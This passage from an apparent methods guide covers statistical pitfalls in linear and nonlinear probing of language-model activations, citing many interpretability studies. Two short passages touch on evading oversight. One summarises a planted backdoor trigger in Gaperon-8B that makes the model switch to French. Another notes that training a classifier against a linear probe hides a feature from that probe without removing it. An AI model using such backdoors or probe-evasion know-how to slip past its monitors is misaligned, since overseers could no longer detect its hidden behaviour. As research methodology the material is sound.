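To test whether two layers differ, the researcher should compare them on the same conversations. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses a similar paired test for predictions of brain activity. It takes the difference between two layers' accuracy for each participant, then randomly reverses the signs of these differences 10,000 times to build the null distribution. A probe study would use conversations or personas in place of participants. Pairing helps because a conversation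 that is difficult at one layer is usually difficult at the next, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. But the researcher has to choose the two layers beforehand, since comparing the highest and lowest points of the curve brings back the search problem.

### Comparing depths between models

Deeper models offer more layers to search, which raises their best score even when there is nothing to find. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analysed this for studies that measure how similar two networks are and report their most similar pair of layers. If the scores for unrelated networks have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum over *m* comparisons is at most

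μ + *C*σ√(log *m*)

where *C* is a constant. For a probe sweep, *m* is the number of layers. Going from 28 layers to 80 raises √(log *m*) by about 15%. The correlation between layers reduces the effect, but it still favours the deeper model. Gröger and colleagues therefore compare each maximum with its own permutation null. After this correction and another for the width of the networks, much of the similarity that earlier studies had reported between large models disappeared.

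Researchers usually compare peaks by relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds to layer 40 of 80. Tenney and colleagues found some support for this in BERT, where the same labels concentrate at roughly the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions. This correspondence may not hold for models with different architectures or training.

Even for models of the same depth, studies may disagree because they measure different things. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike et al., 2025) looked for the layers where statements that fit a persona differ most from statements that don't. In three 32-layer models, the differences were large only in the final third. In Robbani's study, the best heads for different kinds of demographic group ranged from layer 8 to layer 28 of 32. Cintas and Rateike's team measured separation along the directions of greatest variation.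 A persona can be linearly decodable many layers before it dominates those directions, so their result doesn't mean that a persona probe would fail in the first two thirds of the network.

In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens tested whether 16 categories of task, such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation, become decodable in the same order in different models. Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on four models, using 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. The study shows how little can be said about fine differences in that order.

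A rank correlation between two models is based on only 16 points, one per category. Bouwens reports that the study has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only if the true correlation is about 0.65 or higher. The usual approximation gives the same figure. After Fisher's transformation, a correlation has a standard error of 1/√(16 − 3) = 0.277, and 80% power at the 5% level requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.78, which converts back to a correlation of 0.65. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 categories. More prompts would make each category's position more precise but would not add points.

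The order also depended on preprocessing. The standard analysis rescaled each entry of the activations. Rank agreement with that analysis was only 0.287 when Bouwens used raw activations, and 0.101 when each activation was scaled to the same length. Bouwens therefore sorts the categories only into early, middle and late, and finds that spatial navigation and logical reasoning become decodable earlier than some others. Accuracy also dropped in the late layers of Mistral-7B, which differed from the pattern in the other models.

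### Testing the shape of the whole curve

A researcher may be more interested in whether scores change with depth than in which layer scores best. Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026) is mainly about how to test this. It applies the method to benchmark contamination, where a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. Braun trained two-class probes to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions believed to be absent from that data. If the model represents questions it was trained on differently, a probe might detect this, but it could also detect differences in topic or wording.

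In Braun's simulations without contamination, subtracting a text classifier's score from the probe's score gave results that depended on the size of the classifier. When the classifier had 96 input features, a test based on the probe's largest advantage over the classifier gave false positives 3% of the time. With 1,200 features the rate was 99%, because the classifier was harder to fit and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%.

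Braun therefore tested a depth contrast, a weighted sum of the layer scores whose weights add up to zero. If *a*(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ, *w*(ℓ) its weight and *c* the text classifier's score, then

Σ *w*(ℓ)[*a*(ℓ) − *c*] = Σ *w*(ℓ)*a*(ℓ)

because *c* is multiplied by zero. With weights of −1, 0 and +1, for example, scores of 55, 60 and 63 give a contrast of 8 whatever constant is subtracted from all three. The contrast measures how the curve rises or falls and ignores its overall height.

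This assumes that the curve would be flat without contamination. When Braun simulated surface differences that became 50% easier to decode with depth, the contrast gave false positives 72% of the time. In another simulation, the score without contamination fell from 75% at the embedding to 66% at the last layer, and the test lost all its power. Braun then measured a baseline curve by dividing the reference questions into two sets that differed on the surface and running the layer sweep on them. Since the model was believed to have seen none of these questions, the baseline should contain only surface differences. Subtracting it reduced the false-positive rate from 72% to 5%.

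Braun also compared two ways of judging whether the contrast was larger than chance. One was a bootstrap that resampled questions but kept the trained probe fixed, so it left out the variation from refitting. It gave false positives in up to 9% of simulations. The other, a permutation test that refitted the probe for every shuffle, gave them in about 2%. Braun says each setting had only 40 to 60 simulated data sets, so the gap is only a few false positives, though it is in the direction expected from theory.

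On real models, the baseline varied across layers, sometimes widely. Braun examined two small Pythia models, whose training data are public. For WikiMIA, a data set that separates seen from unseen text by date, the baseline varied by 12.6 points across layers in one model and 29.1 points in the other. A classifier without access to either model could tell the two sets apart with about 86% accuracy, so Braun drew no conclusion about contamination from WikiMIA. For four better-matched comparisons, the baseline varied by 2.7 to 3.9 points. Across all six comparisons, the correlation between surface differences and the variation in the baseline was 0.87, though this mostly reflects the gap between WikiMIA and the other four.

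The most demanding test used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They had inserted a random subset of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into the training data either 7 or 50 times. Because the subset was random, the seen and unseen questions shouldn't differ systematically. Braun ran the probe on the full record and on the question alone.

| Copies in training data | Text given to the model | *p* with the baseline treated as exact | Baseline's standard deviation divided by the null's | *p* with the baseline's variation included |
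|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |

The first row's *p* of 0.0075 passes a Holm correction for four tests (4 × 0.0075 = 0.03), but it doesn't account for variation in the baseline, which came from one random division of the reference questions. When Braun repeated the division with eight random seeds, the baseline contrast varied more than the permutation null did. Adding this variation makes the null √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as wide, which reduces the result from 2.43 standard deviations to 1.48 and raises *p* to about 0.07. Braun's simulation gave 0.0745.

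The detection was also doubtful because the signal should have been stronger with 50 copies than with 7 but was not, and because the contrast with 7 copies had opposite signs for the two text lengths. Braun concludes that the method found no contamination in models known to contain it. This leaves open whether the models have a signal that the probe was too weak to detect.

Persona and role studies run the same risk when they subtract the curve of a single random-weights copy, because another copy would give a different curve and might change the result.

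## Why a linear probe can fail when the information is present

Braun's test found no contamination in models known to contain it, and a probe for roles or personas can also miss a real signal. *Excess Separability* calls a negative probe result weak evidence of absence, because the result shows only that the label isn't linearly decodable where the researcher took the activations. Even that narrower conclusion can be wrong if the analysis is faulty. A researcher should check for more ordinary causes before considering whether the model stores the label nonlinearly.

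| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Too few groups | Retrain on a quarter, half and all of the training conversations. If the held-out score is still rising, collect more. |
| Wrong token position | Print the recorded token for a few dozen examples, then probe other positions. |
| Layers not sampled | Probe every layer, including the first few. |
| Poor scaling or penalty | Standardise the activations, try penalties over several orders of magnitude within the training data, and compare training and held-out scores. |
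| Noisy labels | Relabel a random sample by hand, and score the probe on examples whose labels are certain. |
| Dimension reduction | Run the probe on the full activations and on the part that the reduction discarded. |

### Positions, layers, penalties and labels

Mistakes about token position are easy to make and hard to notice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes meant to read the last token of the prompt. In an early version, the recording code kept running while the model wrote its answer, so it stored activations from output tokens instead. The researchers fixed this and added an automatic test for it. They also required the probe to score close to chance on the embedding of the last prompt token, which contains nothing specific to the question. They dropped one combination of model and task that had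 an AUC of 0.634 on this check.

The best layer may be earlier than a sparse sweep covers. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained two-class probes to detect which demographic group a sentence mentioned. They tested every layer of two small models, using data in which only 30% of the sentences mentioned a group. Layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases, and the last layer was never best. The 30-persona study started its sweep about a quarter of the way up each network, so it would have missed a peak that early. Probe accuracy may well peak later for personas than for single words such as "woman", but confirming this would require a full sweep.

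Comparing training and held-out scores helps diagnose a bad penalty. If both are near chance, the penalty may be too strong, or the fitting may have stopped too soon. If the training score is nearly perfect and the held-out score is at chance, the probe has memorised its examples, and a stronger penalty or more data may help. In Hai and Li's experiments, doubling the data reduced the gap between training and held-out AUC by about 6% with *C* = 1 and about 20% with *C* = 0.01.

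Noisy labels can hide even a strong signal. When every sentence mentioned a group, Hai and Li's probes had an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of six models and four kinds of group. They then used 300 sentences, of which only 30% mentioned a group, and labeled the rest at random. With the same models, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

The best possible AUC in that test is about 0.755 for both linear and nonlinear probes. With a strong signal, the probe ranks a random positive sentence above a random negative one if at least one of the two mentions a group, which happens in 1 − 0.7² = 51% of pairs. Its ranking is at chance for the other 49%, so the AUC is 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755.

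A similar calculation works for accuracy with four roles. If a share *η* of the test labels is random, a probe that would have accuracy *a* on correct labels scores

(1 − *η*)*a* + *η*/4

A probe with 40% accuracy scores 32.5% when half the test labels are random. This halves its lead over chance, so detecting that lead takes about four times as many test examples. Noise in the training labels also makes the probe itself worse. In persona data, labels become noisy when a model drops its assigned persona partway through a conversation but every message keeps the persona's label.

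### Ten languages and a two-dimensional subspace

Some researchers use PCA to reduce the dimensionality of activations before training a probe, which can discard the direction that encodes a label if activations vary little along it. Suppose activations vary along three directions. Content produces variances of 2,500 and 100 along the first two. Along the third, user messages average +1 and tool messages average −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each role. The third direction separates the roles almost perfectly but accounts for only 0.04% of the total variance. A researcher who keeps just enough directions to cover 98% of the variance will discard it.

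Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found this in real models. They gave 21 language models 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages, and trained softmax probes at every layer to identify the language. They trained one probe on the full activation, another on the main PCA directions, which covered 98% of the variance, and a third on the remaining directions.

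The full-activation probe had an accuracy of at least 0.96 at every layer of every model. The results for the other two probes depended on the model family.

| Models | Main PCA directions | Remaining directions |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM from 1.1 billion parameters, Qwen3, SmolLM3 (middle layers) | about 0.09 | at least 0.99 |
| BLOOM with 560 million parameters | 0.77 at its lowest | not stated |
| OPT and XGLM | close to the full activation | low |

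Chance is 0.10. An activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, but in the first group of models, two directions covered 98% of the variance at the layer where the effect was clearest, and the information about language was in the other 4,094 directions.

The test set had about 2,000 sentences, enough to put the PCA probe's accuracy at roughly 10% or less, so a shortage of data does not explain the result of 0.09. A researcher running only that probe would have gotten a precise null result for a label that a probe on the full activation could identify at least 96% of the time. Applying PCA to OPT or XGLM would have done little harm, so a reduction that worked on one model needs to be checked again on the next.

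### How many examples a weak signal needs

Suppose a probe for four equally common roles has a true accuracy of 30% on new messages, and a researcher tests it on 100 independent messages. To beat chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the probe has to classify at least 33 correctly. Random guessing gets 33 or more right 4.5% of the time, and 32 or more right 6.9% of the time.

A probe with a true accuracy of 30% gets 33 or more right only 29% of the time, so the test's power, its probability of detecting a real effect, is 29%. The study would miss the signal 71% of the time, even with the right token, layer and penalty.

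Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, gives the formula for the required number of test items. With chance level *p*₀ and true accuracy *p*, it is

*n* = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) × [(*z*₁ + *z*₂√(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))) / (*p* − *p*₀)]²

where *z*₁ = 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and *z*₂ = 0.842 for 80% power. For the role probe,

*n* = 0.1875 × (2.536 / 0.05)² = 482.2

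so the researcher needs 483 messages. The formula uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, as does NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards institute. An exact binomial calculation gives about 500. The number depends heavily on how far the true accuracy is above chance.

| True accuracy (chance 25%) | Independent test items for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 27% | 2,948 |
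| 30% | 483 |
| 35% | 125 |
| 40% | 57 |

These are independent items, and each 500-token conversation in the earlier example was equivalent to only about ten of them, so 483 items would take about 50 conversations. Searching 32 layers with a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to about 1,100 items, though using the maximum statistic should require fewer.

Cross-validation also raises the number of items needed. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, the cross-validated AUC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the formula for a single test set predicts. They therefore widened their null distribution by a factor of 1.4, which requires 1.4² = 1.96 times as many items.

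The calculation covers only the test set. Training the probe on more examples might raise its accuracy above 30%.

### From a non-significant result to an upper bound

A non-significant *p* means that chance could plausibly have produced the score, but a real, weak signal could have produced it too. Suppose that before the study, a researcher thinks the probe's true accuracy is equally likely to be 25% (chance) or 30% (a weak signal). A non-significant result on 100 test messages lowers the probability of a signal only from 50% to 43%, while one on 500 messages lowers it to about 18%.

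To claim that the signal is absent or small, the researcher has to reject the hypothesis that accuracy is 30% or higher, or equivalently show that the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is below 30%. With 100 messages, the probe has to get 22 or fewer right, since a probe with 30% accuracy would do that only 4.8% of the time. But guessing gets 25 right on average, so a probe with no signal would pass this test only 29% of the time. With 500 messages, the probe can get up to 132 right (26.4%), and a probe with no signal would pass about 78% of the time.

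To claim "below 30% at every layer tested", the researcher runs this test at every layer, and every layer has to pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the true accuracy is 30% or more at some layer, the researcher will make the false claim only if that layer passes its own 5% test. With 32 layers, even when there is no signal, the researcher could need up to about 1,300 messages for an 80% chance that every layer passes. Fewer would be enough in practice, because scores at neighbouring layers are correlated.

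An equivalence test adds a lower limit. The researcher might test whether accuracy is below 30% and whether it is above 20%, and claim equivalence to chance only if both tests succeed. The documentation for SAS statistical software describes an exact power calculation for this test on a single proportion. The lower limit is useful for probes because a score well below chance often indicates a fault in the cross-validation.

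*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) shows how the conclusion depends on precision. It tests whether position, a possible confound in a sycophancy benchmark, affects language models' answers. For free-form answers from Qwen3-4B, the effect was 0.7 percentage points on 196 items. The equivalence test rejected effects larger than 4.5 points in either direction (*p* = 0.0415), so the paper reports a confirmed null. For multiple-choice answers from a compressed version of the same model, the estimate was −7.8 points and the limit was 15.2. The paper calls this result unresolved because the test ruled out neither a real effect nor a null.

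The limit of 15.2 was wider because there were fewer items. It is better to set the limit before seeing the data, based on how large an effect would matter. Otherwise a small study gets a wide limit, which makes it too easy to claim equivalence.

An upper bound applies only to the procedure that produced it. A careful claim would describe that procedure: "A softmax probe trained on 2,000 messages and reading the last token had an accuracy below 30% at each of the 32 layers." The ten-language study shows why the claim should also describe the preprocessing.

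### Positive controls

A positive control checks that the analysis can find a signal when there is one. The simplest is a second label known to be decodable from the same activations, such as the object in Enouen and Galhotra's lists. For a persona probe, it could be the language or topic of the conversation. The control should have about as many classes, groups and examples as the label of interest. If the probe also fails on the control, the researcher should look for a fault in the procedure.

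An easy control can't show that the procedure would detect a weak signal. A probe that identifies the language 99% of the time is clearly reading real activations, but the same procedure might still miss a role signal that raises accuracy by five percentage points.

Adding an artificial signal of known size to the activations measures this sensitivity:

1. Shuffle the role labels, keeping groups intact, so that the real signal can't contribute.
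2. Choose a random direction for each role and add a small offset along it to every activation with that shuffled label.
3. Run the whole procedure, including scaling, any dimension reduction, the penalty search and the significance test.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and increase the offset until the procedure detects the signal in 80% of the repeats.

Suppose the four directions are perpendicular and the activations vary independently and normally along them, with the same standard deviation. An offset of 0.19 standard deviations then raises the accuracy of a probe given the correct directions from 25% to 30%. A trained probe has to estimate the directions from a limited number of examples, so it will do worse. If the procedure only detects offsets of at least 0.6 standard deviations, a null result is only weak evidence against an offset of 0.19.

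The researcher has to add the offset before any preprocessing. In the models where PCA kept two directions out of thousands, it would have removed a small random offset along with the language information, so the control would have exposed the problem. However, the control covers only signals like the one the researcher added.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a planted signal to support a claim that an effect was absent, though the analysis had no classifier. One theory predicted that a model's loss would be unusually flat along directions related to persona. A fitted exponent of 2 would mean an ordinary minimum, and a higher exponent would mean a flatter minimum. The exponent for the persona directions was 2.001. When Nadaf planted a flat minimum with an exponent of 4, the fit returned 4.00, so it would have detected flatness of that kind.

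*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal activations of eight language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUC of 0.5007 over 11,216 paired trials, and an equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. As a positive control, Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. As a second positive control, linear probes on the activations detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in two of the models, against a chance level of 50%.

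These controls rule out a broken procedure and a missing signal, but the null result still depends on what was measured. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, so the AUC of its answers was exactly 0.5. But its confidence in those answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647.

### A French signal that French probes missed

A probe can also fail when its training texts express the label differently from the texts it is later used on. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a trigger in its training data. When a particular nine-token Latin phrase follows an English text, the model continues in French.

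Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of ordinary sentences. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer. On English prompts that ended with the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, with the clearest gap at layers 17 to 26. The probability rose to about 1 only at the last layer.

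The trigger's effect nevertheless depended on the activations in those layers. The researchers replaced the last token's activation with one from a run in which noise had destroyed the trigger. Doing this at any single layer removed the model's preference for French. The noise sometimes made the model write gibberish, so they repeated the test with common English words in place of the trigger. This removed about 95% of the preference at the layers they tested (5, 15 and 31).

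Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in directions perpendicular to the model's ordinary French direction, where linear language classifiers can't detect it. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that probes trained on ordinary French don't transfer to triggered text. The paper reports no probe trained on triggered text, and a linear probe trained that way might have detected the signal easily.

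The probes may even have been right, since a triggered prompt consists of English and Latin, and "English" is a reasonable description of the text so far. The trigger changes the language the model is about to write. In ordinary French sentences, the text so far and the next word are both French, so probes trained on them couldn't learn to distinguish the two. The evidence for perpendicular directions is also weak. According to the paper, the difference between French and English activations is consistent across sentence pairs only at layers 0 to 5, so at layers 17 to 26 there is no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to.

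Shallow nonlinear classifiers missed the signal too, which suggests that the problem was the training data rather than the restriction to linear boundaries. A direct test would train a new probe to distinguish prompts ending in the trigger from prompts ending in the same nine tokens in random order, and score it on held-out prompts. The probe would have to read the last token, because by layer 28 corrupting any of the trigger's other eight tokens had almost no effect. The two sets of prompts produce clearly different behaviour, with the model preferring French after 98% of the triggered prompts and 12% of the scrambled ones.

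A persona probe trained on conversations that begin with "You are a pirate" might likewise miss the persona in a model that learned to talk like a pirate through fine-tuning. That failure would show that the prompted and fine-tuned personas don't share the direction the probe relies on. The researcher would need to train another probe on the fine-tuned model to find out whether its persona is linearly decodable.

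### When the ordinary causes are excluded

The geometry of activations can make a linear probe fail even when each property adds its own fixed vector. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that this can happen under superposition, where a model stores more properties than it has independent directions. Suppose two yes/no properties share one direction, the first adding 1 and the second adding 2. The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the activation determines both properties exactly. But the first property is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, and no single cut-off separates those pairs. If the combinations are equally common, a linear probe for that property can't exceed 75% accuracy.

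Other codes, such as XOR, aren't additive in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

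## Testing for nonlinear encodings

An activation can determine a label exactly even when no weighted sum of its entries predicts that label. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can draw curved or disconnected class boundaries, so it may succeed where a linear probe fails. This flexibility also lets it compute labels that the model never represented, which makes its success harder to interpret.

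### Three codes that a linear probe misses

In an XOR ("exclusive or") code, the label depends on whether two features differ. For example, an activation could have two entries, each 0 or 1, with the four combinations equally common.

| | Second entry is 0 | Second entry is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First entry is 0 | same | different |
| First entry is 1 | different | same |

A linear probe computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and predicts "different" when the total is positive. Its totals at the two "same" points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*. Its totals at the two "different" points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b*, which have the same sum. No linear probe can classify all four points correctly, because the first sum would have to be zero or negative and the second positive.

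The best linear probe gets three of the four points right, but training doesn't find it because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the weights and the constant are all zero. The trained probe therefore gives both labels a probability of 50% everywhere. If the probe also receives the product *x*₁*x*₂ as an input, it can classify all four points correctly, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ − ½ is −½ at both "same" points and +½ at both "different" points.

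A linear probe also cannot fully separate the classes if the activations for user messages form a tight cluster and those for tool messages form a ring around it. The probe's regions are convex, so any region that contains the whole ring also contains the cluster. The best linear boundary passes just beside the cluster and puts half the ring on the wrong side, which gives an accuracy of about 75% if the classes are equally common. The squared distance from the cluster's centre separates the classes perfectly.

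In a magnitude code, the label depends on how far the activation lies from zero along some axis, in either direction. A softmax probe can separate three classes at −1, 0 and +1, but not if the two outer clusters have the same label. A researcher who knows about the clusters can give each its own label, train a linear probe on those labels, and then merge the predictions. The same method works for XOR, because the four corners of the square are linearly separable as four classes.

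### A country on the food axis

A small text classifier that circulated in 2026 as a teaching puzzle contains a magnitude code. It predicts eight yes/no features of a short text, such as whether the text mentions a food or a country, and is over 95% accurate on each. Linear probes on the 64-dimensional activations of one hidden layer had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the features. For "country", the linear probe's AUC was 0.487 and a small neural network's was 0.987.

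One solver tested the simplest explanations first. "Country" might have been a logical combination of two other features, but none of 63 combinations matched it more than 51.2% of the time. The length of the activation vector gave an AUC of 0.79, so it explained part of the pattern. A quadratic probe reached 0.973, and its most important axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the "food" direction, so the classifier used one axis for both features.

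| Position on the food axis | Far below zero | Just below zero | Just above zero | Far above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a food | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions a country | no | yes | yes | no |

The squared position on this axis predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The four label combinations were about equally common in the 1,500 texts, so this result didn't come from a correlation between foods and countries.

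A puzzle model proves that a nonlinear encoding is possible, but it is little evidence of how often language models use one. The solver also trained a new classifier with a penalty whenever a linear probe could detect "country". The linear probe's AUC fell to 0.519, but a neural network still reached 0.974, and the classifier remained about 95% accurate. Training against a linear probe can therefore make a feature undetectable by that probe without removing the feature.

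### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known case of a nonlinear code in a transformer turned out to depend on how the researchers defined the labels. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board. Probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the best accuracy across the eight layers.

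| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 20 million random games | 79.6% | 98.3% |
| Trained on championship games | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Random weights | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The last row is the capacity control. Switching from a linear probe to a neural network gained 18.7 points on the model trained on random games but only 1.3 on the model with random weights, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation was not a simple linear one.

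In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained model with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" otherwise. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy for mine, yours and empty, compared with a peak of 75.0% for black, white and empty. Neural network probes for black, white and empty peaked at 98.7%.

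The 75% score shows that the linear colour probe was failing to distinguish black from white. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed at random between black and white would score about 75%.

A disc's colour is the XOR of its "mine" or "yours" label and the player to move, because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained linear probes that predicted whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy. Linear probes can therefore decode both the label and the player to move, but not the colour itself.

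### From discs to speakers

The same thing could happen with identity labels. Suppose agents A and B are negotiating, and a researcher wants to decode who made the current offer from activations at the end of each turn. The model may represent whether the current speaker made the offer. "Agent A made the offer" is then an XOR-type combination of that feature and the current speaker's identity. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe for "agent A made the offer" can score 50% while a probe for "the current speaker made the offer" scores close to 100%.

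Adding agents doesn't remove the problem. With three agents speaking in a fixed rotation, a model could represent whoever made the offer as the current speaker, the previous speaker or the one before that. Each agent's name then corresponds to a different relative position on each of the three turns.

Before trying a nonlinear probe, the researcher should try relative labels, such as "current speaker" or "same author as the last message", or train separate linear probes for A's turns and B's turns. According to Baldwin, Nanda first demonstrated the linear encoding in the Othello model the second way, by training probes only on alternate moves. Both checks reuse the stored activations and need only linear classifiers. But each new label definition adds another chance of a high score by luck, so the maximum statistic should cover all the label definitions as well as all the layers.

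### Choosing a nonlinear probe

If no plausible rewording helps, the usual tools are the following.

| Probe | What it can find | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic features: a linear probe that also receives squares and products of entries | XOR of two features, rings, magnitude codes | The number of products grows with the square of the activation's length |
| Small neural network | Many shapes, including all of those above | Many weights, and results that vary with the random starting point |
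| Kernel classifier, which scores a new activation by its weighted similarity to training examples | Smooth curved boundaries and separate clusters | Sensitive to scaling and to how quickly similarity falls with distance |
| Nearest neighbours | Any shape that the training examples cover densely | Irrelevant variation can dominate the distances |

An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million squares and products, too many to fit with a few thousand examples. Researchers usually reduce the activation to a few directions first. Twelve directions give only 78 squares and products, which were enough for an AUC of 0.99 on the puzzle model. But PCA can discard the relevant directions, as it did with the ten languages, so a failure after PCA is weak evidence against a nonlinear encoding.

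A neural network with 64 hidden units needs about 262,000 weights for the same activation, compared with 20,485 for a five-class linear probe. The network's loss isn't convex, so the researcher should train it from several random starts and decide in advance how to combine the results.

Kernels and nearest neighbours depend on distances, so variation unrelated to the label can obscure the signal, as it did with cosine neighbours in the 30-persona study. A nonlinear probe can therefore miss a signal that a linear one finds. If all four tools fail, the reason may only be too little data. Planting an XOR signal of known size in the activations is a useful positive control.

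Each probe needs its own permutation null, because shuffled scores may spread more widely for a neural network than for a linear probe. A leak between folds can also help a flexible probe more than a linear one. A nearest-neighbour probe, for example, can identify a persona from a single leaked token of the same conversation. Someone who tries four probes on 32 layers should take the maximum score over all 128 combinations in every shuffle.

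The permutation test shows only whether a nonlinear probe decodes the label at all, because shuffling the labels removes the linear signal along with any nonlinear one. The probe may be using only the linear signal. To test whether it beats a linear probe, the researcher can compare the two on the same held-out conversations, using the paired sign-reversal test described earlier for comparing two layers.

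Neither test measures the probe's capacity to compute the label itself. Measuring that requires a control, such as the random-weights model in the Othello study or a text classifier as flexible as the probe. Comparing a neural network trained on activations with a linear classifier trained on word counts is unfair because the network is more flexible.

### Word identity in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes on an identity label across 25 language models. The label was the word's lexeme, its dictionary form, so "walk" and "walked" belong to the same class. The nonlinear probe was a neural network with 64 hidden units. The table shows accuracy on English words at five depths in three of the models.

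| Model | Probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Linear | 84.5% | 79.9% | 61.0% | 65.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Neural network | 79.2% | 95.9% | 90.1% | 88.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Linear | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Neural network | 86.3% | 80.8% | 85.7% | 84.0% | 56.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Linear | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
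| Pythia-6.9B | Neural network | 97.6% | 89.1% | 82.3% | 68.3% | 65.5% |

Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, the neural network probe scores 29 points higher than the linear probe. In Pythia, it scores lower at every depth shown. In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, it scores 7.5%, compared with 53.0% for the linear probe. One likely reason is that the neural network probe has to compress the activation into 64 numbers before choosing among probably thousands of lexemes, while the linear probe can use every direction in the activation. A neural network is therefore not always the more powerful probe when there are many classes.

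Li and Subramani also trained both probes on a control task that gave each word form a random label. In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, selectivity was 11.7 points for the linear probe and 9.6 for the network. Selectivity was generally lower for the network in the other models too. Li and Subramani conclude that some of the network's extra accuracy on lexemes comes from memorisation.

I doubt that this conclusion holds for word identity. Control accuracy, which is accuracy minus selectivity, rose from 49.3% with the linear probe to 80.5% with the network. Since only word recognition helps on the control task, the network was much better at recognising words. The real task requires nearly the same skill, because "walked" is almost always a form of "walk", so selectivity will be low however well the activations identify words. The Qwen result looks like real evidence that word identity is easier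 to decode nonlinearly in the middle layers.

Part of the gap may still come from the loss functions, since the linear probe minimised squared error while the network minimised cross-entropy. A linear probe trained on squared error can end up never predicting a class that lies between others, so a softmax probe might have done better.

An ordinary linear probe is enough for inflection, such as tense or number, because it performed about as well as the network. In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the linear probe scored 95.9% and the network 95.6%, and both had high selectivity.

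### Why nonlinear codes can't be ruled out

A label can be encoded even if both a linear probe and a quadratic probe fail. For example, it could be the product of three features, each equal to +1 or −1. If all eight combinations are equally common, this product is uncorrelated with each feature and with each product of two features, so a quadratic probe stays at chance. A probe with products of three entries would detect it but would miss a product of four. Any finite list of probes leaves out some functions, and a finite data set can't distinguish a label encoded by a complicated enough function from one that isn't encoded.

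Using the most powerful probe available leads to the opposite problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

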